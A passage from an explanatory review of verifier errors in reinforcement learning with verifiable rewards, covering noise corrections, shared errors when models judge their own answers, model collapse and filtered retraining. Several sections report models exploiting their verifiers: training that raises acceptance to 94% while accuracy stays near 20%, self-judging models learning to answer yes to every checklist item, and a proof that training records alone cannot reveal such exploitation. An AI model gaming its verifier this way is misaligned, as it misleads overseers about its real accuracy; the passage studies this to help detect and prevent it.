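The "forward" correction needs only the TPR. It gives accepted answers a weight of 1 − TPR and rejected answers a weight of −TPR, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Right answers get an average weight of zero, while wrong ones get 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −D. Making wrong answers less likely is enough to make right answers more likely, since the probabilities must sum to one.

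GRPO's normalisation would undo either correction applied before it. Subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change that adds the same amount to all rewards or multiplies them by the same positive number. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the normalised rewards.

When errors are random and D is positive, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, so the correction mainly adjusts its size. Egashira and colleagues describe this as effectively a change in the learning rate. Comparisons with uncorrected GRPO are also hard to interpret because they change the normalisation as well as the correction.

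Cai and colleagues found modest gains when the verifier's errors were real. Their main verifier was a rule-based checker that rejected some right answers to maths problems. They estimated its TPR during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. Across four models, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone.

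The gains were much larger in a test with artificial errors. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on their format. Average accuracy fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without correction, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The fall appears to conflict with the sign rule, since D was positive for both kinds of format.

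Corrections of this type cannot fix an exploitable error. In the three-group example, the backward correction with the starting rates gives correct answers an average reward of 1.00 and exploitable ones 1.25. Because the exploitable answers earn more, accuracy still tends to zero. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against exploitable errors, but they report that the forward correction failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

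### What the verdicts cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record alone is not enough for a developer to notice exploitation and stop in time. They consider a verifier that accepts every right answer and also some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 80% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 72% of all answers are right. If training raises acceptance to 84% but also raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong to 20%, only 67% of all answers are right. Their condition for exploitation is that, at some point in training, the loss from a larger share of wrong answers among those accepted outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

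The proof compares two worlds with the same model and the same verifier. In one, every accepted answer is right, and in the other, some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, so it produces the same answers, rewards and weights with the same probabilities in both worlds. A monitor with access only to a record of those answers, rewards and weights therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds. For the same reason, no adjustment based on that record is guaranteed to reduce wrong accepted answers without also reducing right ones.

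This is a worst-case result. A developer who notices made-up program output in the answers can easily tell that something is wrong, but that takes knowledge from outside the loop. Moya and colleagues add such knowledge through audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted answers are right. They use the audits to adjust each training update so that wrong accepted answers become less likely and right ones more likely. In their language-model experiment, accuracy fell while the reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the fall in accuracy.

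Occasionally using a perfect verifier can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used one every tenth step, training that would have plateaued mostly just took longer, but they had to use it every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. By that point the faulty verifier accepted nearly everything, so almost all the useful training signal came from the perfect one.

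## A model judging answers that share its own mistakes

A model that verifies its own answers tends to accept the same mistakes that it makes. A shared error is a mistake that the verifier accepts for the same reason that the generator made it. Because of shared errors, the number of problems a verifier can solve and the number of its verdicts that are correct can both be misleading measures of its quality in self-verification. Two verifiers that solve equally many problems can differ greatly in how many shared errors they accept.

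### Two verifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose a generator solves 70% of a set of problems. The verifier works out its own answer to each problem, is also right 70% of the time, and accepts the generator's answer if the two match. Every problem has ten equally likely wrong answers.

If the generator and verifier make errors independently, the verifier accepts 70% of right answers. It accepts a wrong answer only if it also makes a mistake and chooses the same one of the ten wrong answers, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

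Now suppose the verifier resembles the generator. It matches 95% of the generator's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, but its own accuracy is still 70%. For 1,000 problems, the counts are:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (accepted) | 490 | 665 |
| Both wrong with the same answer (accepted) | 9 | 240 |
| Only the generator right | 210 | 35 |
| Only the verifier right | 210 | 35 |
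| Both wrong with different answers | 81 | 25 |

With independent errors, 490 of the 499 accepted answers are right, a precision of 98%. With shared errors, 665 of the 905 accepted answers are right, a precision of 73%. D falls from 0.67 to 0.15, but the share of correct verdicts falls only from 78% to 73%, so the problem is easy to miss if we measure only that share.

These rates are pooled over problems, but filtering can improve the answer to a given problem only if the verifier can tell right answers to that problem from wrong ones. If the generator always gave the same answer to a given problem, the verifier could only decide which problems to leave unanswered. In the shared case, it would leave 9.5% unanswered and be right on 73% of the rest, but a user who needed an answer to every problem would still get only 70% of them right. Resampling reaches 98% on every problem only if both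 models have a 70% chance of being right on each one and their errors are independent within each problem.

Verdict accuracy also doesn't reliably show whether a model will improve its answers by revising the ones it rejects. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that most models in its tests judged their own answers correctly 60% to 80% of the time. Yet the share of correct answers that revision made wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers it corrected. Making the checks stricter or more lenient only traded spoiled correct answers against uncorrected wrong ones.

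### Judging one's own answers and other models' answers

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks covering maths, logic, science and general knowledge. They compared how models checked their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Verifiers wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Experiments with 144 pairs of models confirmed that the main measure, verifier gain, predicts the benefit of resampling until the verifier accepts an answer. The prediction improved as the limit on attempts rose from three to ten.

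Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers and largest when they verified answers from other families. Better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept those of other families. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were in content and wording. Among 108 pairs from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers and gains were smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike.

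Shared errors are a natural explanation, but there are others. A strong model that checks answers from other model families is mostly checking weaker models, whose lower accuracy leaves more room for improvement. Some newer models also check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model may find little that the first one missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

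*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of shared errors more directly. Six vision-language models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how often each verifier accepts answers overall and how convincing each generator's mistakes are.

All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer when they had produced it themselves, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At these ratios, a verifier that accepts 60% of comparable errors from other models would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

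This can happen without the model recognising its own writing. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested a model on wrong answers it had not written. The model replaced 99% of the answers that were unrelated to the question and 93% of those that were easy to spot as wrong, but only 75% of those that were hard to spot. Its verdict depended on how plausible an answer looked, and a model's own errors usually look plausible to it.

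There is also evidence that models are worse at judging answers they cannot improve. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult requests. They had Qwen3-8B revise each damaged answer twice, once with a hint about the error and once without. For the cases where only the revision with the hint fixed the error, they asked Gemini 3 Flash which revision was better.

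Gemini 3 Flash chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the original error without a hint, and 72.2% of the time when it needed one. Some errors may be harder for any model to fix and to notice, so this gap does not prove that the weakness is specific to one model.

A stronger judge helped in one case but not in another. When choosing between Qwen3-8B's revisions, Qwen3-8B was right 67.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.8%. But on the errors that Gemini 3 Flash had needed help with, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were each right about 54% of the time.

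### How far acceptance can exceed accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studies what happens when training selects for these plausible mistakes. If a is the model's accuracy and q is the verifier's acceptance rate, then

q − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR)

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. Since the FPR cannot exceed 1, the gap is at most 1 − a. A model that is right 20% of the time can therefore seem up to 80 percentage points better than it is, and a model that is right 90% of the time can seem at most 10 points better.

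Zhou calls this ceiling falsifiable, which is true only if a is the accuracy before training. Training could lower accuracy and widen the gap beyond the ceiling. If a is the current accuracy, the ceiling always holds, because a verifier can accept at most 100% of the answers.

To test it, Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K problems using its own verdicts. The model had to return a final answer and a short explanation in a fixed format, with its usual long reasoning switched off. It wrote four answers per question and judged them without an answer key. Training then made accepted answers more likely than rejected answers to the same question. After two rounds of this, the results on 1,319 test problems were:

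| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| FPR (one run) | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| D (one run) | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The gap of about 74 points is close to the ceiling of 79. The original model, kept unchanged as the judge, also accepted many more of the new wrong answers, so the verifier had not simply become more lenient. These answers were neatly structured but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were shorter than the wrong answers the judge had accepted before, so added length does not explain why it accepted them.

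Accuracy did not rise at first, even though D was 0.31, partly because D is pooled over problems and partly because the model had little to gain from this kind of training. Rewarding it for truly correct answers raised accuracy by only about 3 points. The experiment is therefore clear evidence of exploitation but weaker evidence that self-judging prevented an improvement.

Reasoning was switched off to keep accuracy low. With reasoning on, the Qwen models started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. Low accuracy did not always lead to exploitation. When Gemma-3-12B trained on its own verdicts, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs without any gain in accuracy, while the other two runs showed no such rise.

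### Why more judges may not help

A developer might try to catch shared errors by accepting an answer only if several models all accept it. Zhou assumes that each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, and that the judges are otherwise independent. Under these assumptions, the panel's false positive rate is at least the product of the judges' individual false positive rates.

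For example, suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and half do not. Each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others, so each has an FPR of 0.5. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 0.5³ ≈ 13% of the time. Instead, all three accept 73% of the plausible ones and 0.1% of the others, or about 37% of all wrong answers. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, all three accept 73% of wrong answers.

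Requiring agreement still helps in this example, since a single judge's FPR would have risen to 90%, but it cannot remove errors that every judge accepts. Zhou proves that this limit applies to any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer.

The panel in Zhou's experiment consisted of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In one run, they unanimously accepted 44% of Qwen's wrong answers before its self-training and 55% afterwards. The strictest single judge accepted 57% afterwards, so the other two caught almost no additional wrong answers. Using the whole panel as the reward made the share of wrong answers it accepted rise more, from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that played no part in the training rose from 56% to 85%.

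The proof covers judges that find the same kinds of answers plausible, but not a panel in which one member runs a program or a proof checker, because that member can reject an answer that looks right to all the others.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's proposed remedy is to make the judge write down its own final answer first and accept only an exact match. The judge can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

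FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on problems the generator got wrong

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the GSM8K problems on its own, which gives a ceiling of about 0.07. Telling the judge to recompute the solution before scoring left the false positive rate (FPR) at 0.72. When the judge had to write its own answer first, with the other answer still in view, the FPR fell to 0.012. Hiding the other answer worked about as well, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

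Zhou concludes that seeing an answer anchored the judge, pulling its own solution toward that answer. An FPR so far above the ceiling does show that the judge was not solving the problem independently and then comparing answers. But a judge that skipped the calculation would also have a high FPR, so the result does not establish that anchoring was the cause.

The upper bound on the FPR depends on the judge's accuracy on the problems that the generator fails. In the example with shared errors, the judge solves 70% of all problems but only 35 of the 300 that the generator gets wrong. The bound is therefore 0.88, which is consistent with the FPR of 0.80. Committing to an answer first protects the judge against accepting a wrong answer only if the judge can solve the problem.

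That condition held on GSM8K because a strong solver was, in effect, checking a weak one. The judge and the generator had the same weights, but the judge could reason and solved 93% of the problems, while the generator could not and solved about 20%. The gap came from the judge's extra computation.

When Zhou used this reliable judge's verdicts as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented exploitation, but the generator's accuracy stayed almost flat.

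A programming test is closer to ordinary use because the generator was free to reason. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the best one. With the same 1.7B model as the judge, the acceptance rate of the chosen programs exceeded their true pass rate by 59 points. Having the judge commit to its own solution first widened that gap to 64 points, although it narrowed the gap for an 8B judge from 38 to 23 points. The remedy therefore failed when the model was checking its own work with no advantage in ability.

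Jin and colleagues found the same limit with medical images. When a model had answered wrongly and then solved the question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79% of the time. Hiding the first answer keeps it from influencing the second, but the model still has the weakness that caused the error. Accepting answers that matched the second attempt let through about 90% of wrong answers, compared with 73% for ordinary checking.

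Zhou tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the most dramatic results come from answers written with reasoning suppressed. The test in which a model committed to an answer while seeing the other one used only 128 problems. The method also needs final answers that a program can compare, so it does not apply directly to essays or advice.

### When checking is a different calculation

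Self-verification has worked better when the verifier could use a different procedure from the generator. To test this, He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 8 and 25 and a target of 49, one solution is 25 + 8 × 3. Finding a solution may mean trying many expressions. With four numbers there are up to 7,680, counting different orders, operations and brackets. But checking a wrong attempt such as (25 − 8) × 3 = 51 takes only two steps.

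He and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's own verdicts as the reward. They prompted the verifier to check that the expression used each number exactly once and only permitted operations, then to calculate the result and compare it with the target. The prompt also ruled out looking for a new solution. A separate program measured true accuracy.

Both models became more accurate on other puzzles and ended well above the accuracy reached by rewarding the model's confidence in its text. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as an attempt to exploit the verifier. The verdicts then recovered while true accuracy kept rising.

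The recovery in the verifier's accuracy is weaker evidence that self-verification helped than the rise in the generator's true accuracy. Even a verifier that accepted every answer would give more correct verdicts as the generator improved, because more of the answers would be right.

Even when a task has an easier procedure for checking answers, the verifier has to carry it out for the model to improve. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with the detailed prompt but not with a shorter one that listed similar checks. A version trained to follow instructions improved with both prompts, from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

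He and colleagues classify this reward as external because it relies on checking being easier than generating. But the model judged the answers without an outside program, so it could still have made arithmetic mistakes. The task did supply an explicit test that used different steps from the search. The generator usually failed because it didn't find a combination, and the same model can still add up the numbers correctly when checking an answer.

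The results of Lu and colleagues fit this pattern only partly. Verification brought larger gains in maths, sudoku and logic puzzles than in factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Multiplying both sides of the equation by a few random vectors will very probably expose a wrong matrix product, although Lu and colleagues say there is no shortcut for checking one. But a verifier benefits from this shortcut only if it uses it, and self-verification gains stayed small across all their tasks.

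Jin and colleagues tried to create a suitable test for tasks that do not provide one. Their method, MirageCheck, takes an answer the model has accepted and has the same model produce a rival answer without seeing the first. The model then names a visible feature that would distinguish the two. In a fresh session, with both answers hidden, it looks only for that feature. Finally, it compares both answers with the recorded observation and keeps the original only if the observation supports it.

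Across six models and five datasets, MirageCheck lowered the average false positive rate from 73% to 40% and raised D from 0.11 to 0.22, though D did not improve on the dataset of expert-level questions. When models revised their answers over five turns, ordinary self-checking lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. MirageCheck's extra structure prevented this loss but produced no lasting gain, leaving accuracy at 41.3%.

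### Checklists and labelled examples

Many requests have no single right answer, and no simple calculation can check a response. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a project at the AI company Cohere, instead splits each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The reward is the share of questions the verifier answers with yes.

In an example from Dash and colleagues, a user asks for two mystery novels in a numbered list, with authors and reasons, ending in "Happy reading!" An answer that leaves out the authors meets four of the five requirements and earns a reward of 0.8. If the model is its own verifier, it can raise the reward to 1 by adding the authors or by wrongly accepting the answer without them.

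Averaging several verdicts reduces random error. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of K independent verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K), or 0.031 for eight verdicts. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit for eight verdicts is 0.141, so averaging achieves only half the reduction. Averaging does not correct a consistent tendency to accept a certain kind of mistake.

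Partial credit also changes the goal, because it rewards answers that fail the request as a whole. Dash and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a checklist still gives a more accurate training update than one overall verdict. With an eight-item checklist and the error rates they measured for GPT-OSS-20B, the guarantee covers a failing answer only if it meets less than about 46% of the requirements. It does not cover a near miss like the book list without authors, though a checklist may still help there.

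They trained Command R7B, a Cohere model with about 7 billion parameters, on requests with precise requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists. IFEval, a benchmark that checks such requirements with exact rules, gave these scores:

| Verifier during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, as it changes | 400 | 55.1% |
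| A frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| Exact rules | 200 | 87.2% |

Without safeguards, the model learned to answer yes to almost every checklist question, and its score fell by about 19 points. Dash and colleagues give two reasons. First, the verifier starts out too confident about the kinds of answers the generator produces easily. Second, because the generator and verifier share weights, an update can raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient instead of improving the answers.

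Freezing the verifier removes the second problem. With the frozen copy, there was no collapse but also no improvement, even when another model wrote the checklists. Splitting a request into small questions was therefore not enough to make this verifier useful. Shared errors could explain this result, but the starting model may instead have been a poor judge of anyone's answers.

To stabilise self-verification, Dash and colleagues combined several measures. They trained the model to give correct verdicts on labelled examples, meaning answers for which the correct verdict on each requirement was already known. They collected several verdicts per question to reduce random variation. They also penalised yes votes on answers that had failed at least one checklist item, and in some runs they added recent answers to the verifier's training data, labelled by the model's own votes. After 100 steps,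 the scores were:

| Labelled examples, plus | Votes per question | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | 3 | 74.8% |
| Weaker penalty | 3 | 75.6% |
| Penalty and recent answers | 3 | 76.3% |
| Penalty and recent answers | 8 | 77.0% |

The best run gained about 3 points over the starting model. It was much shorter than the run that collapsed, so it does not show whether training would have stayed stable if it had continued.

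The labelled examples were probably essential, because the other measures can miss the most serious shared errors. If the verifier consistently accepts a wrong answer on every item, extra votes only confirm the mistake, and the penalty does not apply. Training on recent answers then labels the wrong answer as correct and reinforces it. Only information from outside the model's own votes can correct the error. However, all four stabilised runs used labelled examples, so the experiment does not show how the other measures would have performed without them.

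## Repeated retraining on answers the verifier accepts

Freezing the verifier stops it from becoming more lenient, but the model can still learn the verifier's mistakes. Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains the model on whichever of its latest outputs the fixed verifier accepts. In a simple statistical model, we can calculate where this process ends.

### Model collapse

Without a filter, the process tends to make the model worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse. Ordinary sampling errors are enough to cause it, even with no reward to exploit. If each round's dataset has M examples, an output with probability 1/M is missing from about 37% of such datasets, and a model that copies its data exactly can never produce a missing output again. Rare outputs therefore disappear first, and eventually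 only one output is left. For a normal distribution repeatedly refitted to samples of a fixed size, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. They also fine-tuned a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. Later models predicted real text less well, but the damage was minor when each round kept a random 10% of the original data.

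### A regression model with a verifier

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of filtering synthetic data in linear regression, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus normally distributed noise. The developer wants to learn the true weights.

The verifier has its own set of weights, called its centre. It can only accept or reject an example, and it accepts if the output is close enough to what the centre predicts. Its bias Δ is the distance between its centre and the true weights.

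Yi and colleagues choose the synthetic inputs so that the problem splits into separate problems, each with one unknown number. For each number, the developer starts with n₀ real measurements. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of these measurements has a mean squared error of 1/n₀. The developer then generates new measurements around this average, with the same amount of noise. The verifier accepts those within h of its centre, and the average of n₁ accepted measurements becomes the new estimate.

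After one round, apart from smaller terms,

mean squared error = m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀

The three constants describe the measurements the filter would accept from a set generated around the true value. The constant m₁ is their average error, m₂ is their variance and m₃ is their third central moment, which reflects how lopsided their distribution is.

The first term is sampling noise, which a larger synthetic dataset reduces. The second is the bias the verifier adds. The third is mostly what remains of the starting error. If the starting estimate is too high, the verifier rejects more of the high measurements than of the low ones, which brings the average back down. This multiplies the starting error by about m₂, which is always below 1.

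A round helps if the total is below 1/n₀. With plenty of synthetic data and a small bias, the condition is roughly

m₁² < (1 − m₂²)/n₀

The right side shrinks as n₀ grows, so a slightly biased verifier can help a model trained on little real data and harm one trained on a lot.

### An accurate verifier and a biased one

Take n₀ = 100, n₁ = 10,000 and h = 2. The starting error is 0.0100.

If the verifier's centre is exactly right, m₁ and m₃ are zero and m₂ is 0.774. The error after one round is 0.774/10,000 + 0.599/100 ≈ 0.0061. The verifier rejects only about 5% of measurements, but these are the most extreme, so removing them has a large effect on the average.

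If the centre is too high by 0.15, then m₁ = 0.034, m₂ = 0.769 and m₃ = 0.056. The error is about 0.0001 + 0.0012 + 0.0059 = 0.0072, which is still an improvement.

To see what happens in later rounds, note that each round multiplies the estimate's distance from the verifier's centre by about 0.774. With 10,000 accepted measurements per round, this gives:

| Round | Error with an accurate verifier | Error with a centre 0.15 too high |
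|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.0061 | 0.0072 |
| 2 | 0.0037 | 0.0073 |
| 3 | 0.0023 | 0.0088 |
| 4 | 0.0015 | 0.0107 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0194 |
| (limit) | 0.0002 | 0.0227 |

With the biased verifier, the best time to stop is after the first round, and by the fourth the estimate is worse than at the start. The acceptance rate doesn't reveal this decline, because it is highest when the estimate equals the verifier's centre (95.4%) and slightly lower when the estimate equals the true value (95.2%).

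With these settings, one round helps if the bias is below about 0.28. Repeating the process indefinitely helps only if the bias is below about 0.10, the typical size of the starting error. With a bias of 0.5, even the first round doubles the error, to 0.020.

### Where repeated retraining ends

Yi and colleagues prove the general result. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the verifier's centre is at most

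ρ^(2k) × (starting squared distance) + accumulated sampling noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1. In the example, ρ is the 0.774 by which the distance shrinks each round. If the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit, the noise term vanishes and the estimate converges to the verifier's centre. It reaches the truth only if the verifier is unbiased.

A stricter filter makes the estimate converge faster to the same value. With h = 1 instead of 2, ρ falls to 0.29, so both the early gain and the later harm arrive sooner. Without a filter, ρ would be 1, so nothing would pull the estimate toward any particular value, and the sampling errors of successive rounds would add up.

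The theorem requires a verifier that rejects both measurements that are too high and measurements that are too low. Yi and colleagues prove that if the verifier rejects only measurements that are too high, the estimate eventually drops below any given level.

Refitting moves this model's average but leaves its noise unchanged, so each round produces new extreme measurements for the verifier to reject. The model therefore keeps changing after the first round, unlike the perfectly trained model in the section on filtering. A language model that learned to produce only accepted answers would stop changing earlier.

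### Experiments with digits and news summaries

In simulations with eight unknown weights, 100 real examples and 800 synthetic ones, the formula closely matched the measured change after one round. In 60-round runs with a biased verifier, the estimates converged to the verifier's centre.

Yi and colleagues then trained a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, on only 500 handwritten digits. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic and retrained the generator on them. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower for better images. The best retrained generator reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.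 Retraining on unfiltered images made the results much worse.

The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 images, so retraining gave the generator information from images it had never seen. Verifiers trained on fewer images led to early plateaus or a decline.

A second measure, based on how probable the generator makes real test images, shows the reversal that the theory predicts. Lower is again better. In 50-round runs, this measure improved until about round 10 to 15, then got worse while the FID kept improving. It ended near 111, compared with 92 for a generator trained on all the real images. The verifier selected for realistic appearance, and the generator kept improving on that but got worse on a quality the verifier did not check.

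Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M to summarise news articles, then retrained it for 15 rounds on the best 12.5% of its own summaries. Performance rose and then levelled off with this filtering, but fluctuated around its starting value without it. The filter compared each summary with a human-written one, so the experiment did not test a biased verifier.

### Why a stricter filter is not always better

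A strict filter can fail even if it never makes a mistake. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a similar regression in which the verifier accepts an output only if it is within δ of the correct value. The inputs now vary at random, so the filter also affects which inputs remain in the training data.

If the generator adds little noise, its output for a given input is nearly fixed. A strict filter then mostly keeps inputs on which the model was already accurate, and training on them teaches it little. With more noise, some outputs are close to correct by chance even where the model is usually wrong, and training on these can correct it. Too much noise is also harmful, so an intermediate amount works best. Sheen and Zhou compare this noise to the sampling temperature in language models.

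Repeated retraining reduces the initial error quickly when the noise is large relative to δ. If s is the standard deviation of the noise, each round multiplies the contribution of the initial squared error by at most (2/9) × (δ/s)⁴. This factor is 0.014 at δ/s = 0.5, but the theorem holds only if δ/s is small enough and there are enough accepted examples. Some sampling error remains however many rounds the developer runs.

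A stricter filter can also hurt performance when training updates only some of the weights, because the frozen weights still contain errors and fewer examples remain to average out their effect. In a test on predicting human ratings of sentence similarity, an intermediate threshold gave the lowest error whether training updated all of the weights or half of them. Noise in the human ratings used for filtering may have contributed to this result.

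### A threshold for yes-or-no labels

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more optimistic result for an imperfect verifier. The paper studies a single round in which a generator labels examples from two equally common classes and gets a share p of the labels wrong. The verifier decides independently for each example, keeping a correct label with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR. The developer then trains a linear classifier on the remaining labeled examples.

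With unlimited data, and under conditions on how the examples are distributed, the outcome depends on whether p is below

p* = 1 / (1 + FPR/TPR)

The trained classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on every example if p is below p*, and gives the opposite answer on every example if p is above p*.

The condition p < p* is equivalent to (1 − p) × TPR > p × FPR, which means that more than half of the accepted labels are correct. The classifier learns one rule from all the examples together, and with unlimited data, a correct majority is enough to determine the right rule.

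A positive D puts p* above one half. The verifier then makes it possible to learn from a generator that is wrong more than half the time, but a positive D does not guarantee success. Here are the two verifiers with D = 0.4 from the section on filtering, used with a generator that is wrong 70% of the time:

| TPR | FPR | D | p* | Accepted labels that are correct | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
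| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 46% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 68% | 100% |

Both verifiers improve the data, but only the second improves it enough. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two rates, not their difference.

A positive D is not necessary either. If the generator is wrong 20% of the time, a verifier with TPR = 0.5 and FPR = 0.8 lowers the share of correct labels from 80% to 71%. Training still succeeds because the generator's error rate is below p*, which is 0.38 here, so the classifier can average out the errors.

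This averaging explains much of the contrast with Yi and colleagues' model, in which the verifier's bias shifts the accepted data in a consistent direction, so more data cannot remove that shift.

### Testing the threshold

Feng and colleagues trained a small Transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices. It was accurate to within 1% on 20.2% of test matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was accurate for 60.4% of matrices. But choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability gave an accurate answer for only 19.2%, so the model's probabilities did not help it find the better answers.

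Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the generator's answers. Even with 10 million unfiltered answers, the new model was less accurate than the generator. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. They also tested verifiers that accepted all accurate answers and some inaccurate ones, and the new models overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65. The generator's error rate was about 0.80, so the theory predicted the trend better than the exact turning point.

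The result also depended on which model was trained. In a test with a 2% tolerance, the generator started at 66% accuracy. Fine-tuning it on one million of its own answers that had passed a filter lowered its accuracy to 61.8%, while a new model trained from scratch on such answers scored 72.1%.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries that were closest to the human-written ones gave a better model than training on the entire original dataset. Training on the summaries to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability also gave a better model than the one that wrote them. Selecting summaries with a fine-tuned Llama-3 did no better than random selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2.

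The success of self-selection on news is consistent with its failure on eigenvalues, where the model chose among answers to the same question. For news, the model chose which articles to train on, from a much larger pool than it had seen before. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to this change in the articles.

### When the verifier is the model itself

Both theories take the verifier as given. In Yi and colleagues' model, a frozen copy of the starting model would be centred on the starting estimate, so retraining would keep returning the estimate to that point. This would prevent collapse but bring no improvement, because the copy's bias would equal the generator's error. In the numerical example, 100 unfiltered rounds would raise the error from 0.010 to 0.020, while filtering with the frozen copy would hold it near 0.0102. A copy updated after every round would not give the estimate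 a fixed point to return to, because the copy's centre would move with the estimate.

Li and colleagues express the same limit in terms of information. If S is the signal that the verifier provides, then

I(X; next Z) ≤ I(X; current Z) + I(X; S | current Z)

The last term measures the information about the facts X that the signal adds to what the current weights Z already contain. A signal from a frozen copy of the model can only add information that the model has lost since the start of retraining.

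In Feng and colleagues' setting, the loss is more immediate. One of their verifiers is a classifier that rejects any label it disagrees with. If the same classifier produced the labels, it accepts all of them, so TPR and FPR are both 1 and p* falls to one half, as if there were no filter. A verifier that shares only some of the generator's errors would fall between this case and a verifier that shares none. The developer would need correct labels from elsewhere to measure its TPR and FPR.

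*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) analyses a further risk, which arises when a verifier is based on only a limited part of the data. The verifier selects outputs that resemble that part, so the generated data becomes less varied over repeated rounds.

The regression argument need not apply if a language model checks its answers with a different calculation from the one it used to produce them. Lee and Liang found some evidence of this when they compared their three-part check with a plain question about correctness. One part of their check is to reconstruct the question from the solution and see if it matches the original. The 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 4.9 points on the two maths competitions with the plain question and 8.4 with the three-part check. However, they trained for only one round, and they warn that this kind of training can reinforce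 a model's systematic mistakes.

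## Generator and verifier changing together

A frozen verifier may limit how much a model can learn from it, so some developers update the verifier too. *J-Zero* (2026) retrains its judge during self-play for this reason, together with a challenger that sets tasks and a solver that answers them. When a model verifies its own output, the generator and verifier share weights, so each update to the generator also changes the verifier unless the developer keeps an old copy as the judge.

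### The solver-verifier gap

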